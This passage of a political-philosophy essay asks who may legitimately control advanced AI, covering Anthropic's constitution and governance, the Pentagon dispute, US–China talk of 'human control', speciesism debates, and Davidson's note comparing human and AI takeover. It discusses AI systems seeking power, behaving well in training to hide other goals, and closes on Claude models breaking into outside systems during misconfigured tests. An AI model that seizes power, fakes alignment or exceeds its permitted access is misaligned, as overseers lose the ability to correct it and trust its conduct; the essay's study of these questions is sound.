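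Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has tried to build limits on its own power into its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) announced a long document that explains how the models should behave and why, which Anthropic uses to train them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, gain or concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a process generally regarded as fair, whether others will still be able to check or undo it, and whether they are acting openly.

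These questions overlap heavily with authorisation and accountability, so a ruler who means well can still fail Anthropic's own standard, as the operator would even if she were kind.

But Anthropic has also kept the main power over Claude for itself. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic largely provides that oversight. It justifies this role by pointing out that existing laws and norms make it responsible for the model, not by claiming to be especially wise. Those laws and norms authorise Anthropic as they authorise any firm to run its own business, but no electorate has considered whether one firm should oversee a mind that millions of people rely on.

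A trained refusal gives more protection than a written promise. It could, for instance, stop an employee acting alone who tried to misuse Claude. It gives much less protection against the company as a whole, which can rewrite the constitution and train another model. Hobbes argued that covenants need a power to enforce them, and here the only party with that power is the company that made the promise.

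### Who controls Anthropic?

If outsiders have to rely on Anthropic, it matters who can overrule its managers. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), after the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own.

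All the other shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the votes, so they lose any simple-majority vote even if they all agree, just as B and C lose to A. This means public investors can have almost no control over Anthropic even if they own most of it.

One argument for this structure is that it may protect the company's costly safety promises, since the founders and trustees can refuse if investors want to drop them. The ban on directly holding stock gives the trustees less reason to care about the share price. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do that without losing the vote. This is close to Mansbridge's idea of selecting people with the right motives instead of relying on punishment. But a founder who gives away most of their shares and keeps the vote also loses less money if a decision turns out badly, and the structure does nothing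 to stop the founders from dropping the promises themselves.

The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. Neither arrangement gives a vote to people who use Claude or might lose their jobs to it. They have to depend on weaker checks, such as the courts, the press and the option of buying from a competitor. Buying elsewhere would stop working as a check if one company got far enough ahead of the others.

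### The company or the Pentagon?

Letting an elected government decide how AI is used would solve only part of the problem, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the company wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

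The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The government has a point, because an army doesn't fully control a weapon if the supplier can change how it behaves. The government also clearly has the better claim to authorisation. Americans elected the president, who commands the armed forces, and they can elect someone else. If Anthropic, which nobody elected, could veto military operations, voters would lose some of their control over the army to a private company.

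But winning an election doesn't authorise a president to do whatever he likes. Hobbes himself wrote that when people limit what a representative may do, his acts beyond those limits aren't theirs. In the United States, the constitution and the courts set the limits. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Judges have therefore ruled both for and against the government, and as of mid-November the appeals court's decision stood.

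Dulany's argument helps distinguish the two uses that Anthropic objected to. Mass surveillance of Americans would fall on voters, who could punish the government for it, provided they found out and the surveillance hadn't made opposition too dangerous. Autonomous weapons would mostly threaten people abroad, who have no vote in American elections and, like the colonists, can't count on voters to feel what is done to them. Anthropic's restriction might have protected them, but only for as long as Anthropic wanted it to, because they can't hold the company to account either.

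### "Human control" by which humans?

The same gap appears when governments speak for humanity. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control" and serves people's well-being (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). Before the meeting, Donald Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi again told Trump that AI should always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

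The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to count as involved.

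If the aim is only to stop a machine from starting a war by itself, it may not matter which human is involved. A general who can refuse to launch an attack is a safeguard whoever appointed him. But as an account of humanity's control over AI, the formula leaves out nearly everything Pitkin's tests cover. The operator could honestly sign it, because her AI is always under human control and she is personally involved in every major operation.

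China and the United States together have a little over a fifth of the world's people. American voters authorised Trump and can replace his party, while Xi has never faced a competitive national election. The other four-fifths of the world authorised neither of them, and whether the two men serve their interests depends on something like Dulany's condition, that those who decide must share the consequences with those they decide for. Both leaders would suffer with everyone else if an AI started a nuclear war, so people elsewhere have some reason to trust them on that danger, but much less reason to trust them on how to share the wealth AI creates or whether to use AI against smaller countries.

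Trump was more specific about the humans in question when he met Xi in Shenzhen, saying there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). He has two years left in office, and his successor could ignore an unwritten understanding.

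## Does sharing a species give a reason to support someone's bid for power?

The day before the operator took power, she was looking for allies. She told them that an AI was about to escape everyone's control and seize the world for itself, and that she could seize it first. She asked for their help on the grounds that she was human and the AI wasn't. She didn't claim that anyone had chosen her or that she would rule well.

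Her appeal has three steps:

1. People may favour their own species.
2. She is human, and her rival is an AI.
3. So people should back her.

Philosophers have argued about the first step for half a century. Critics call it *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. But someone could accept the first two steps and still have no reason to help her.

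### Why humans matter more to humans

Bernard Williams defended the first step in his late essay *The Human Prejudice*. Some critics say that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans are important to the universe. Williams replied that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. People who put humans first need only mean that humans are more important to us.

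Other critics compare this preference to racism. They ask why "because she's human" should be a reason to save someone's life when "because he's white" is no reason to give someone a job. Williams thought the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of a race's members rather than just naming the race. But people who hear that there are humans in a burning building will try to rescue them without any claim about what humans are like.

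Williams admitted that, despite this difference, favouring humans could still be a prejudice, just a deeper one. But he thought the usual alternative had no firmer basis. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, holds that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because of traits such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why those traits should matter when being human doesn't, since we value both. Claiming that the world is better for containing rational beings, regardless of who is there to think so, would assume that the universe has a point of view, which Williams denied.

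### Aliens who would manage us

Williams tested the idea by imagining that aliens come to Earth. If they came to eat us, he thought, we should defend ourselves without stopping to debate their rights. His hard case involves kind, reasonable aliens who know far more than we do about running a peaceful society. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs.

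Some humans would collaborate with the aliens, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thought this banner would appeal to a loyalty to their species that people already value. Anyone who rejects that loyalty on principle ought to join the collaborators. They might even have to agree if the aliens wisely concluded that the universe would be better off without us. Williams wrote that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

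AI systems resemble these aliens more than they resemble animals. Williams pointed out that animals can't ask us for justifications, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. He thought this would change if we met creatures who could answer back, as AI systems already can.

He was wary of group loyalty, though, because it often comes with coercion, lies about outsiders and violence. He also noticed that many people distrust it in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. By that standard, humans resisting an AI ruler would have a good claim to such loyalty, but the operator, who is about to dominate everyone, would have a poor one.

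### Is species loyalty just a prejudice?

Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a burn hurts a pig as much as it hurts a person, the pig's pain counts as much. This principle also explains what is wrong with racism, which gives less weight to the same pain because of the sufferer's race. Loyalty can't explain that, because racists can also say they are being loyal to their own race.

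Many utilitarians correct for bias by imagining an observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams objected that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it so unbearable that they would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answered in 2009 that the observer would take on happiness as well, and that only "an extreme pessimist" would expect the observer to want that. Grau (2016) quotes this reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* but sides with Williams. Grau thinks no sane, decent person could bear that much suffering, however much joy came with it.

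Grau may be right about what a person could bear, but this does little to weaken Singer's argument, because a judge can weigh two people's injuries fairly without feeling either of them. Williams showed that we can't care equally about all suffering, which leaves open whether we should give it equal weight when we make rules or choose a government.

Another objection, from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, is that being human is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and neither seems morally important. If we discovered that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't care, so Savulescu concludes that species can't be what matters to us. Grau replies that we would still call them human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it.

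That is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes species loyalty less useful against AI. If silicon neighbours can count as human because they share our lives, an AI that had lived among people for generations might count too. Grau also argues only that being human can be one legitimate consideration. He leaves open how much it counts for and allows that a nonhuman could sometimes have equal or higher moral status.

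### Humans or persons?

Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, argues that speciesism isn't necessarily a "mere prejudice". Someone who has thought carefully and still finds it obvious that human pain matters more than animal pain is relying on a moral intuition, as Singer does when he takes it as obvious that suffering matters at all.

GREEA's *Nouvelle publication de F. Jaquet, « What's Wrong with Speciesism »* gives the philosopher François Jaquet's summary of Kagan's case against Singer. Kagan argues that Singer's principle of equal consideration has a problem on either of two readings. On the first, equal interests always count equally, which faces counterexamples. If either an arsonist or his victim had to suffer a burn, many people would think the victim's interest counted for more, even if the pain would be the same. On the second, equal interests count equally unless there is a morally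 relevant difference between the beings who have them. But Singer and the speciesist disagree about whether species is such a difference, so Singer can't simply assume that it isn't.

Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2015) that Kagan had misconstrued both his argument and the principle. Doran Smolkin, in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, also rejects Kagan's account of what makes something a mere prejudice. Kagan's defence seems too generous, since many slaveholders had firm intuitions about whose pain mattered. A firm intuition is some evidence, but it is weaker evidence when the people who have it benefit from it.

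Kagan also doubts that most people are speciesists. Superman comes from another planet, but few readers would think his pain matters less than Lois Lane's. Kagan suggests that people instead care about *persons*, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time, and about beings who could have been persons, such as a human born with severe brain damage. He calls this view *modal personism*. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, defends the more common view that most people are speciesists, citing how they treat animals.

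If Kagan is right, the operator has misjudged her audience, because a self-aware superintelligence would be a person too, and being human would give her no advantage over it.

### Are human values better than AI values?

Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective. He expects humans to become a shrinking part of a world full of AIs. He thinks AIs will probably be conscious, and that those that learn from human writing will probably share many of our moral concepts, even if their aims differ from ours. People already respect the rights of humans whose values they detest, and he would treat AIs the same way. He also doubts that humans would be kinder than AIs, because humans invented factory farming.

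One commenter, Emre Kaplan, replied that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so it is worth taking time to learn more before making them. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another commenter pointed out that the industrial revolution's good results don't prove that caution would have been wrong beforehand. Kaplan's argument is a good reason not to hurry into handing power to AIs, and an equally good reason not to hand power permanently to a human.

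Barnett says he gives the people alive today substantial extra weight, and that he does this by choice, because he thinks morality is arbitrary. So he and Williams both allow people to care more about some beings than others, but they disagree about whether the favoured group should be the human species or the people alive today.

He expects AIs to get jobs, trade and campaign for legal rights, and he wants them to have some control over the future alongside humans. He isn't arguing for an AI dictator either, since someone who gives every mind equal weight has no reason to want a single mind, human or AI, in charge of all the rest.

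In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander takes a position between Barnett's and Williams's. He could accept AIs as our successors if they were conscious individuals who cared about things like art and philosophy, but not an unconscious machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips. Something about the first case still bothers him, and he explains it with a story about an alien fleet.

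Scientists intercept the fleet's messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with their own hopes and dreams. Alexander thinks we should still stop them if we can. He says it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks resistance is justified because everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to let AIs replace us if they didn't do it by force.

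This argument is more convincing than loyalty because it explains why the victims of a conquest may fight back even if the conquerors are cleverer or happier. But it also applies to human conquerors, such as the English colonists. If people may resist any conqueror who takes their lives or liberty, they may resist the operator too, and she can't cite the alien fleet as a reason for them to support her.

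### Loyalty to the ruled

The second step of the operator's appeal is true, but she describes a contest between one human and one AI in which the other 8.2 billion people appear only as possible helpers. They are human too, so any loyalty owed to her because of her species is also owed to each of them.

Suppose someone counts human interests k times as much as equal AI interests, where k can be as large as they like. If the operator's bid would benefit her by G, harm everyone else by a total of L, and affect no AI's interests, this person would value the bid at k(G − L). Changing k changes the size of the result but never turns a loss into a gain, so someone who counted humans a million times as much as AIs would oppose the bid whenever an impartial person would.

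If two humans compete for power, their shared species gives no reason to prefer either one. If one human wants to rule all the others, any reason to support her because she is human applies equally to each of the billions of people she would rule, so on balance it favors them.

The factor k matters only when an AI's interests are at stake, as they might be if the rival ruler were an AI. Even then, it may not help the operator. Suppose her rule would leave each of her subjects three units worse off than they are now, and the AI's rule would leave them two units worse off. Someone who cares about humans should prefer the AI, unless the operator herself would gain billions of units. The more they care about humans, the more strongly they should prefer the AI.

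Williams would probably object to treating loyalty as a number by which to multiply welfare, since he thought of it as part of a person's identity. But his comparison of loyalty to humanity with a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques supports the same conclusion. A separatist who wants Basques to run their own affairs needn't support a Basque who wants to be their dictator, and has a good reason to oppose him.

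People have even backed an outsider against one of their own. In 1688, seven prominent Englishmen invited William of Orange, a Dutch prince, to bring an army to England against their king, James II. They thought James threatened the country's laws and religion, and they didn't think inviting a foreigner was disloyal to England. James's supporters disagreed, but the dispute was about what would be good for England, and pointing out that James was English would have been an odd way to settle it.

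### Survival, welfare and rule

Loyalty to humanity could mean wanting the species to survive, wanting people's lives to go well, or wanting some human to be in charge. The operator's appeal relies on the third meaning but gets most of its emotional force from the first two.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. The first is that a world with more happy lives is better, other things being equal. The second is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. The second reason would count against human extinction even if a species of equally happy AIs replaced us.

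Wanting humanity to survive is not by itself a reason to want a human ruler. Gorillas can survive in a reserve that humans run, and people might survive for millions of years under an AI that looked after them. A human ruler could let nearly everyone die and keep just enough people alive to continue the species. Someone whose only aim is humanity's survival should support whichever contender is less likely to cause human extinction.

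People also tend to think of humanity as more than all the people alive. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means in debates about extinction, compares this idea to a corporate entity that exists independently of its members. A ruler could use this idea to claim, even sincerely, that she was devoted to humanity while treating actual humans as expendable.

The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour letting it end. If he is right, the case for survival rests on the attachments and projects of billions of people, and the operator could stop them from finishing any of those projects.

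Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes philosophers' views of human extinction. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so everyone's violent death would be terrible, but the end of humanity would add no further loss. A *further-loss view*, such as one based on Frick's final value, also counts the loss of humanity itself. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. People who hold either of the first two views should work hard to stop an AI from killing everyone, but they would have the same reason to stop a human from doing it, because they object to the killing or the loss of humanity.

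The remaining possible reason is wanting some human to be in charge, whatever happens to everyone else. People do sometimes care who rules them, and not only how well. Many people in European colonies wanted independence even where the colonial officials were competent. But they wanted to govern themselves, and having a ruler from the same country isn't enough for that. Equatorial Guinea became independent from Spain in 1968. Under its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, perhaps a third of the population died or fled the country before a coup removed him in 1979.

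### If only two rulers are left

A version of the operator's argument still holds. Suppose the only remaining possibilities are that she rules forever or that an AI does. Both would treat people equally well, and humanity would be equally likely to survive under either. Her being human could then reasonably break the tie.

Someone might want decisions about human life to come from a being who was once a child, has been ill and has lost people she loved. This preference is coherent, and Williams's resisters wanted something like it even though the aliens were kind. Barnett presumably wouldn't be persuaded, and he might add that the AI's own wish to rule deserves some weight. But nobody has shown that people must be impartial about everything, and using shared species only to break ties requires little partiality.

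However, if being human counts only slightly in a ruler's favor, it can only settle a choice between rulers who are otherwise almost equally good. Two rulers with permanent power over everyone would probably differ by far more than that, and their subjects couldn't measure the difference in advance. Being human might be evidence that a ruler shares people's values, but then the reason to support her is how she is likely to treat them, not her species.

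She must also keep making the decisions, because the tie-breaker depends on that. If she ends up following her superintelligence's advice on everything, she no longer makes them.

### If people can still share power

The operator made her appeal before she took power, when other outcomes were still possible. Governments might have agreed to limit AI, or several groups might have kept one another in check. Her allies had to consider how their help would affect the chances of those outcomes, as well as the AI's chance of taking power.

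Suppose shared human control is worth 1 and rule by the AI is worth 0. Rule by the operator is worth t, which is close to 0 if she and the AI would treat people alike and only the tie-breaker separates them. Suppose also that helping her raises her chance of ruling by b, lowers the chance of shared control by a, and lowers the AI's chance by b − a. Helping her then changes the expected value of the future by bt − a, so it is worthwhile only if t is greater than a/b.

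Suppose that without help, there is a 70 percent chance of shared control, a 20 percent chance that the AI takes over and a 10 percent chance that the operator does. With help, the chances are 30, 10 and 60 percent. Helping her halves the risk of an AI takeover, but it also lowers the chance of shared control by 0.4 (a) and raises hers by 0.5 (b). Helping her is therefore a mistake unless her rule would be worth more than 80 percent as much as shared control. If it would be worth only 5 percent as much, helping her could be justified only if at least 95 percent of her gain came from the AI's chance rather than from the chance of shared control.

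If the AI would kill everyone, t could be much higher, and helping her might be right. But the reason would be to save lives, which would be just as good a reason to help a kind AI against a murderous human. Her being human would still count only as the tie-breaker.

So while shared control is still possible, the operator's being human could justify helping her bid only if shared control had almost no chance anyway, or if the help hardly reduced that chance. She is a bad source on both points, since she gains if people believe they must choose between her and the machine. Her allies could also make that belief true by helping her, because every person who gives up on shared control makes it less likely.

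### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Something like this argument came up early in OpenAI's history. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' emails.

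Musk had his own reason to distrust Google. According to a report that Alexander quotes, Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" at Musk's 44th birthday celebration that year for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human. Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said the insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He also testified that Page had said human extinction "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (Invezz, 2026).

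This account of a private argument comes from Musk, who was trying to win a lawsuit. If it is accurate, Williams would have sided with him, and Alexander would have objected to Page's indifference to the killing. But it doesn't follow that Musk should have controlled the technology, and within two years his colleagues were worried about him controlling it.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold most of the equity. On September 20 his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you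 chose to".

OpenAI (2024) published the whole email while Musk was suing it, and had reason to choose emails that made him look bad. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reports the passage about absolute control, from emails that came out in the court case. The line about Hassabis comes from Musk's colleagues' description of his fears, though Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes it to Musk himself. Musk did complain in 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

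Musk's plan was less extreme than the word "dictator" suggests. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined an eventual board of about 16, of whom he would appoint four. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board opposed them, "we should probably lose".

The details were less reassuring, because adding or removing a director would need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block it. Musk would have had the right to appoint four, so he could have stopped the board from growing and kept the control he had promised to give up. He had also told his colleagues that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they expected the company to matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI.

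All the possible dictators in Sutskever and Brockman's email, including Musk, were human, so species loyalty couldn't have given them a reason to back one over another. Their argument depended on a third option, since they said they could "create some other structure that avoids this possibility". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that "discussions are over".

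At the trial, Altman said the founders hadn't thought AGI could be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract that said so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

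On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, or whether Musk would have given up control if his colleagues had let him have it.

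## Would a human ruler treat people better than a ruling AI would?

The operator's allies might have backed her because they expected her to treat them better than an AI would, which is a better reason than loyalty to their species. She has been hungry and frightened, and she probably loves somebody, so she may understand what people need and care about it a little. Nobody can assume that of an AI. On this view, her being human matters because it is evidence about her values, and other evidence could outweigh it.

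### A ruler picked by lottery

Suppose a share p of people want some outcome for everyone, where p is more than half, and the rest want the opposite. Under majority rule, a share p get what they want. Now suppose a lottery picks one person to decide instead. With probability p she agrees with the majority, and a share p are satisfied. With probability 1 − p she agrees with the minority, and only a share 1 − p are. So the average share of people who get what they want is

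p² + (1 − p)².

| Share who want the outcome | Satisfied under majority rule | Satisfied under a random ruler, on average | Satisfied under a ruler with minority tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 1% |

If a share p of people agree, choosing a ruler by lottery satisfies a smaller share of people than majority rule does, by (1 − p)(2p − 1) on average. The gap is largest when 75 percent of people agree, since a random ruler then satisfies only 62.5 percent on average. It almost disappears when nearly everyone agrees. For example, hardly anyone wants children to starve, so a random human ruler would probably feed them.

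Even if a ruler chosen by lottery would do well on average, when 99 percent of people agree on a question, there is still a 1 percent chance of a result that nearly everyone hates. A permanent ruler also decides many questions. Suppose there are 100 important ones, 99 percent of people agree on each, and people's answers to different questions are independent. Then only 37 percent of people side with the majority on all 100. Real opinions cluster, so the real share is probably higher. Still, plenty of decent people have one strange conviction, which does little harm because they can't impose it on anyone.

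Choosing a ruler by lottery is fairly safe only because the choice is random. If p is the share of people with majority tastes and q is the chance that the ruler has minority tastes, the average share of people satisfied is (1 − q)p + q(1 − p). When p is 99 percent and the ruler is chosen at random, q is 1 percent and the average is 98 percent. If the way people come to power raises q to 10 percent, the average falls to 89 percent, and if q reaches 50 percent, the average falls to 50 percent.

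The same formula applies to an AI ruler. In this model, the better ruler is the one less likely to reject what most people want, so being human is an advantage only if it lowers q.

The model takes p as given, but people's agreement today may depend on how little power they have. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, imagine a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who support the same policies now. If one of them could remake the world, the result might seem a terrible loss to the other two. Grace and Young also give the counterargument that people's values might turn out to be fairly similar, perhaps after a lot of reflection. The model is also limited to two outcomes, but a ruler of either kind might choose something that nobody else wants at all.

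### The average person and the average AI

Davidson (2025) compares the two kinds of ruler in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he wrote for the research group Forethought and calls a rough research note. He starts with an average human and an average AI, neither of which has seized power. He thinks the AI is clearly nicer, because people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI systems of early 2025 were patient, honest and kind.

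He thinks we should expect this from how humans and AI models came about. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. Growing up in a society corrects some of this, but other people can't read our thoughts or watch us all day, so we can still benefit from subtle selfishness. AI models also learn about selfishness and cruelty from the huge amounts of human writing they first train on. But companies then train them further on feedback about their answers, which rewards only behaviour that looks nice and helpful. Developers can also monitor a model constantly and reward it for good behaviour far more often than any parent could reward a child.

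Davidson sees a gap in this argument. As AI systems become more capable than the people rating them, training may increasingly reward them for tricking people into overrating their work. He also doesn't infer that nice AI systems won't seek power, since humans seek it all the time.

### The ones who would actually seize power

Neither the average AI nor the average person takes over the world, so the relevant comparison is between the AIs that would seize power and the humans who would. Davidson thinks this comparison favours humans at first sight.

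His reason is that we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values. Most people like friendship, games and love, even if some also want awful things. An AI might have much better values than people do, or might care about something bizarre. If only those with bad values seize power, the group that varies more will supply the worse rulers, even if its average member is better.

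Some made-up numbers show how AIs could have better values than humans on average, while the AIs that seize power have worse values than the humans who do. Suppose we score everyone's values on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Anyone who scores below −2 would seize power if they could. About 2 percent of humans and 16 percent of AIs score that low, and those humans average −2.4 while those AIs average −3.6. If AIs varied no more than humans do, the AIs that seized power would average −2.3, slightly better than the humans. So the result depends almost entirely on how much AI values vary, which is what we know least about.

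Davidson graphs this argument but then says it isn't quite the right way to think about the problem. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect other people's rights and the law while pursuing them. Someone who wants to end poverty could decide to take over the world to do it. In AI research, *corrigibility* means a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. If an AI takes over, its developers have clearly failed to make it corrigible, but they may still have given it decent values. Davidson therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence that the AI isn't corrigible and only moderate evidence that its values are bad.

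He also doubts that an AI's goals would be very alien to us, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines pick up. Learning more about the world might change an AI's goals greatly, but it might change human goals too.

Davidson also expects anyone who seizes power for themselves to be more likely than most people to have *dark triad* traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). He thinks an AI is much less likely than a human to want revenge or enjoy others' suffering, because nobody would train it to and an AI with alien goals would have no use for cruelty. However, many people behave badly as a means to an end, and someone who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat others. A human ruler might therefore treat people better once her position was safe.

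Davidson also puts a lot of weight on competence. An AI that had taken over the world would presumably be too clever to make huge mistakes, for example in dealing with threats. But he grants that a human who followed an AI's advice could do just as well. The operator has a superintelligence to advise her, so this point counts against her only if she ignores its advice.

Davidson also warns against extrapolating too far from the AI systems of early 2025, because future ones will probably be trained much more on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a computer scores the results. That training might give a system a dislike of falling behind schedule, or a habit of avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly need. An AI with such drives could waste most of the future on things no human would value. He expects it would still do a fair amount of good, because its makers would also have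 trained it to be helpful and honest. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

### Kind, or acting kind?

The note appeared on LessWrong under the same title, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and started a long argument in the comments. One reader concluded that Davidson's own arguments favoured a human ruler.

The user evhub, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even an AI that seized power would probably have kept many of the good values its makers gave it. If it is hard, the AI's values would probably be bad, and the reasoning in the note fails. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affected how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it was, and evhub said it affected both. In evhub's view, alignment would be easy if companies mostly trained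 on human text with a little feedback. But evhub expected them to use much more training that rewards results, and thought this would make alignment much harder.

Another commenter said that Davidson had ignored much of the history of machine learning, in which systems have often learned goals their trainers never intended. One system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Someone else replied that this shows only that an AI may care about the wrong thing. They said the example is no evidence that AI goals will be alien, because people understand what a ruler is. The commenter accepted this and said they had only an intuition that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to understand.

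The same commenter thought an AI ruler was much more likely to cause human extinction, since almost no competent human wants that. Others weren't so sure, because nobody has ever had enough power to stop needing other people. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he needed its members. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better, he might have killed nearly everybody. The commenter answered that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, such as love, admiration or obedience, and they couldn't get these if humanity were extinct. A sceptic predicted that a dictator would find AI companions funnier, friendlier and better-looking than the humans they replaced.

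This objection to an AI ruler seems right but incomplete. Human rulers have usually wanted to keep subjects, and an AI might not. But a ruler who wants to be feared has a reason to keep people alive and frightened. Wanting other people to exist makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't make the survivors' lives good. The commenter still thought almost any outcome was better than extinction, because things can improve again as long as some people are left.

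The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems may only seem nice. A capable AI that wanted power would behave well in training whatever its real goals were, because its developers would change it if it behaved badly. Its good behaviour would be very weak evidence of what those goals are. Another commenter replied that someone who plays a part in every situation has become that person, and asked whether there was any evidence that Claude would behave differently if it believed it ruled the world. A third pointed out that ruling the world would be so unlike anything in training that earlier good behaviour might not carry over.

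Human politicians also have reasons to behave well until they win. But voters can learn from thousands of years of human rulers, while nobody has yet seen what an AI does with absolute power.

### How nice were AI systems in 2026?

Davidson wrote about AI systems that mostly answered questions. By 2026, AI systems were working on their own for many hours at a time, which gives much better evidence about how they behave when nobody directs each step.

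In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests in which they had to find hidden information on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the models could get online. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

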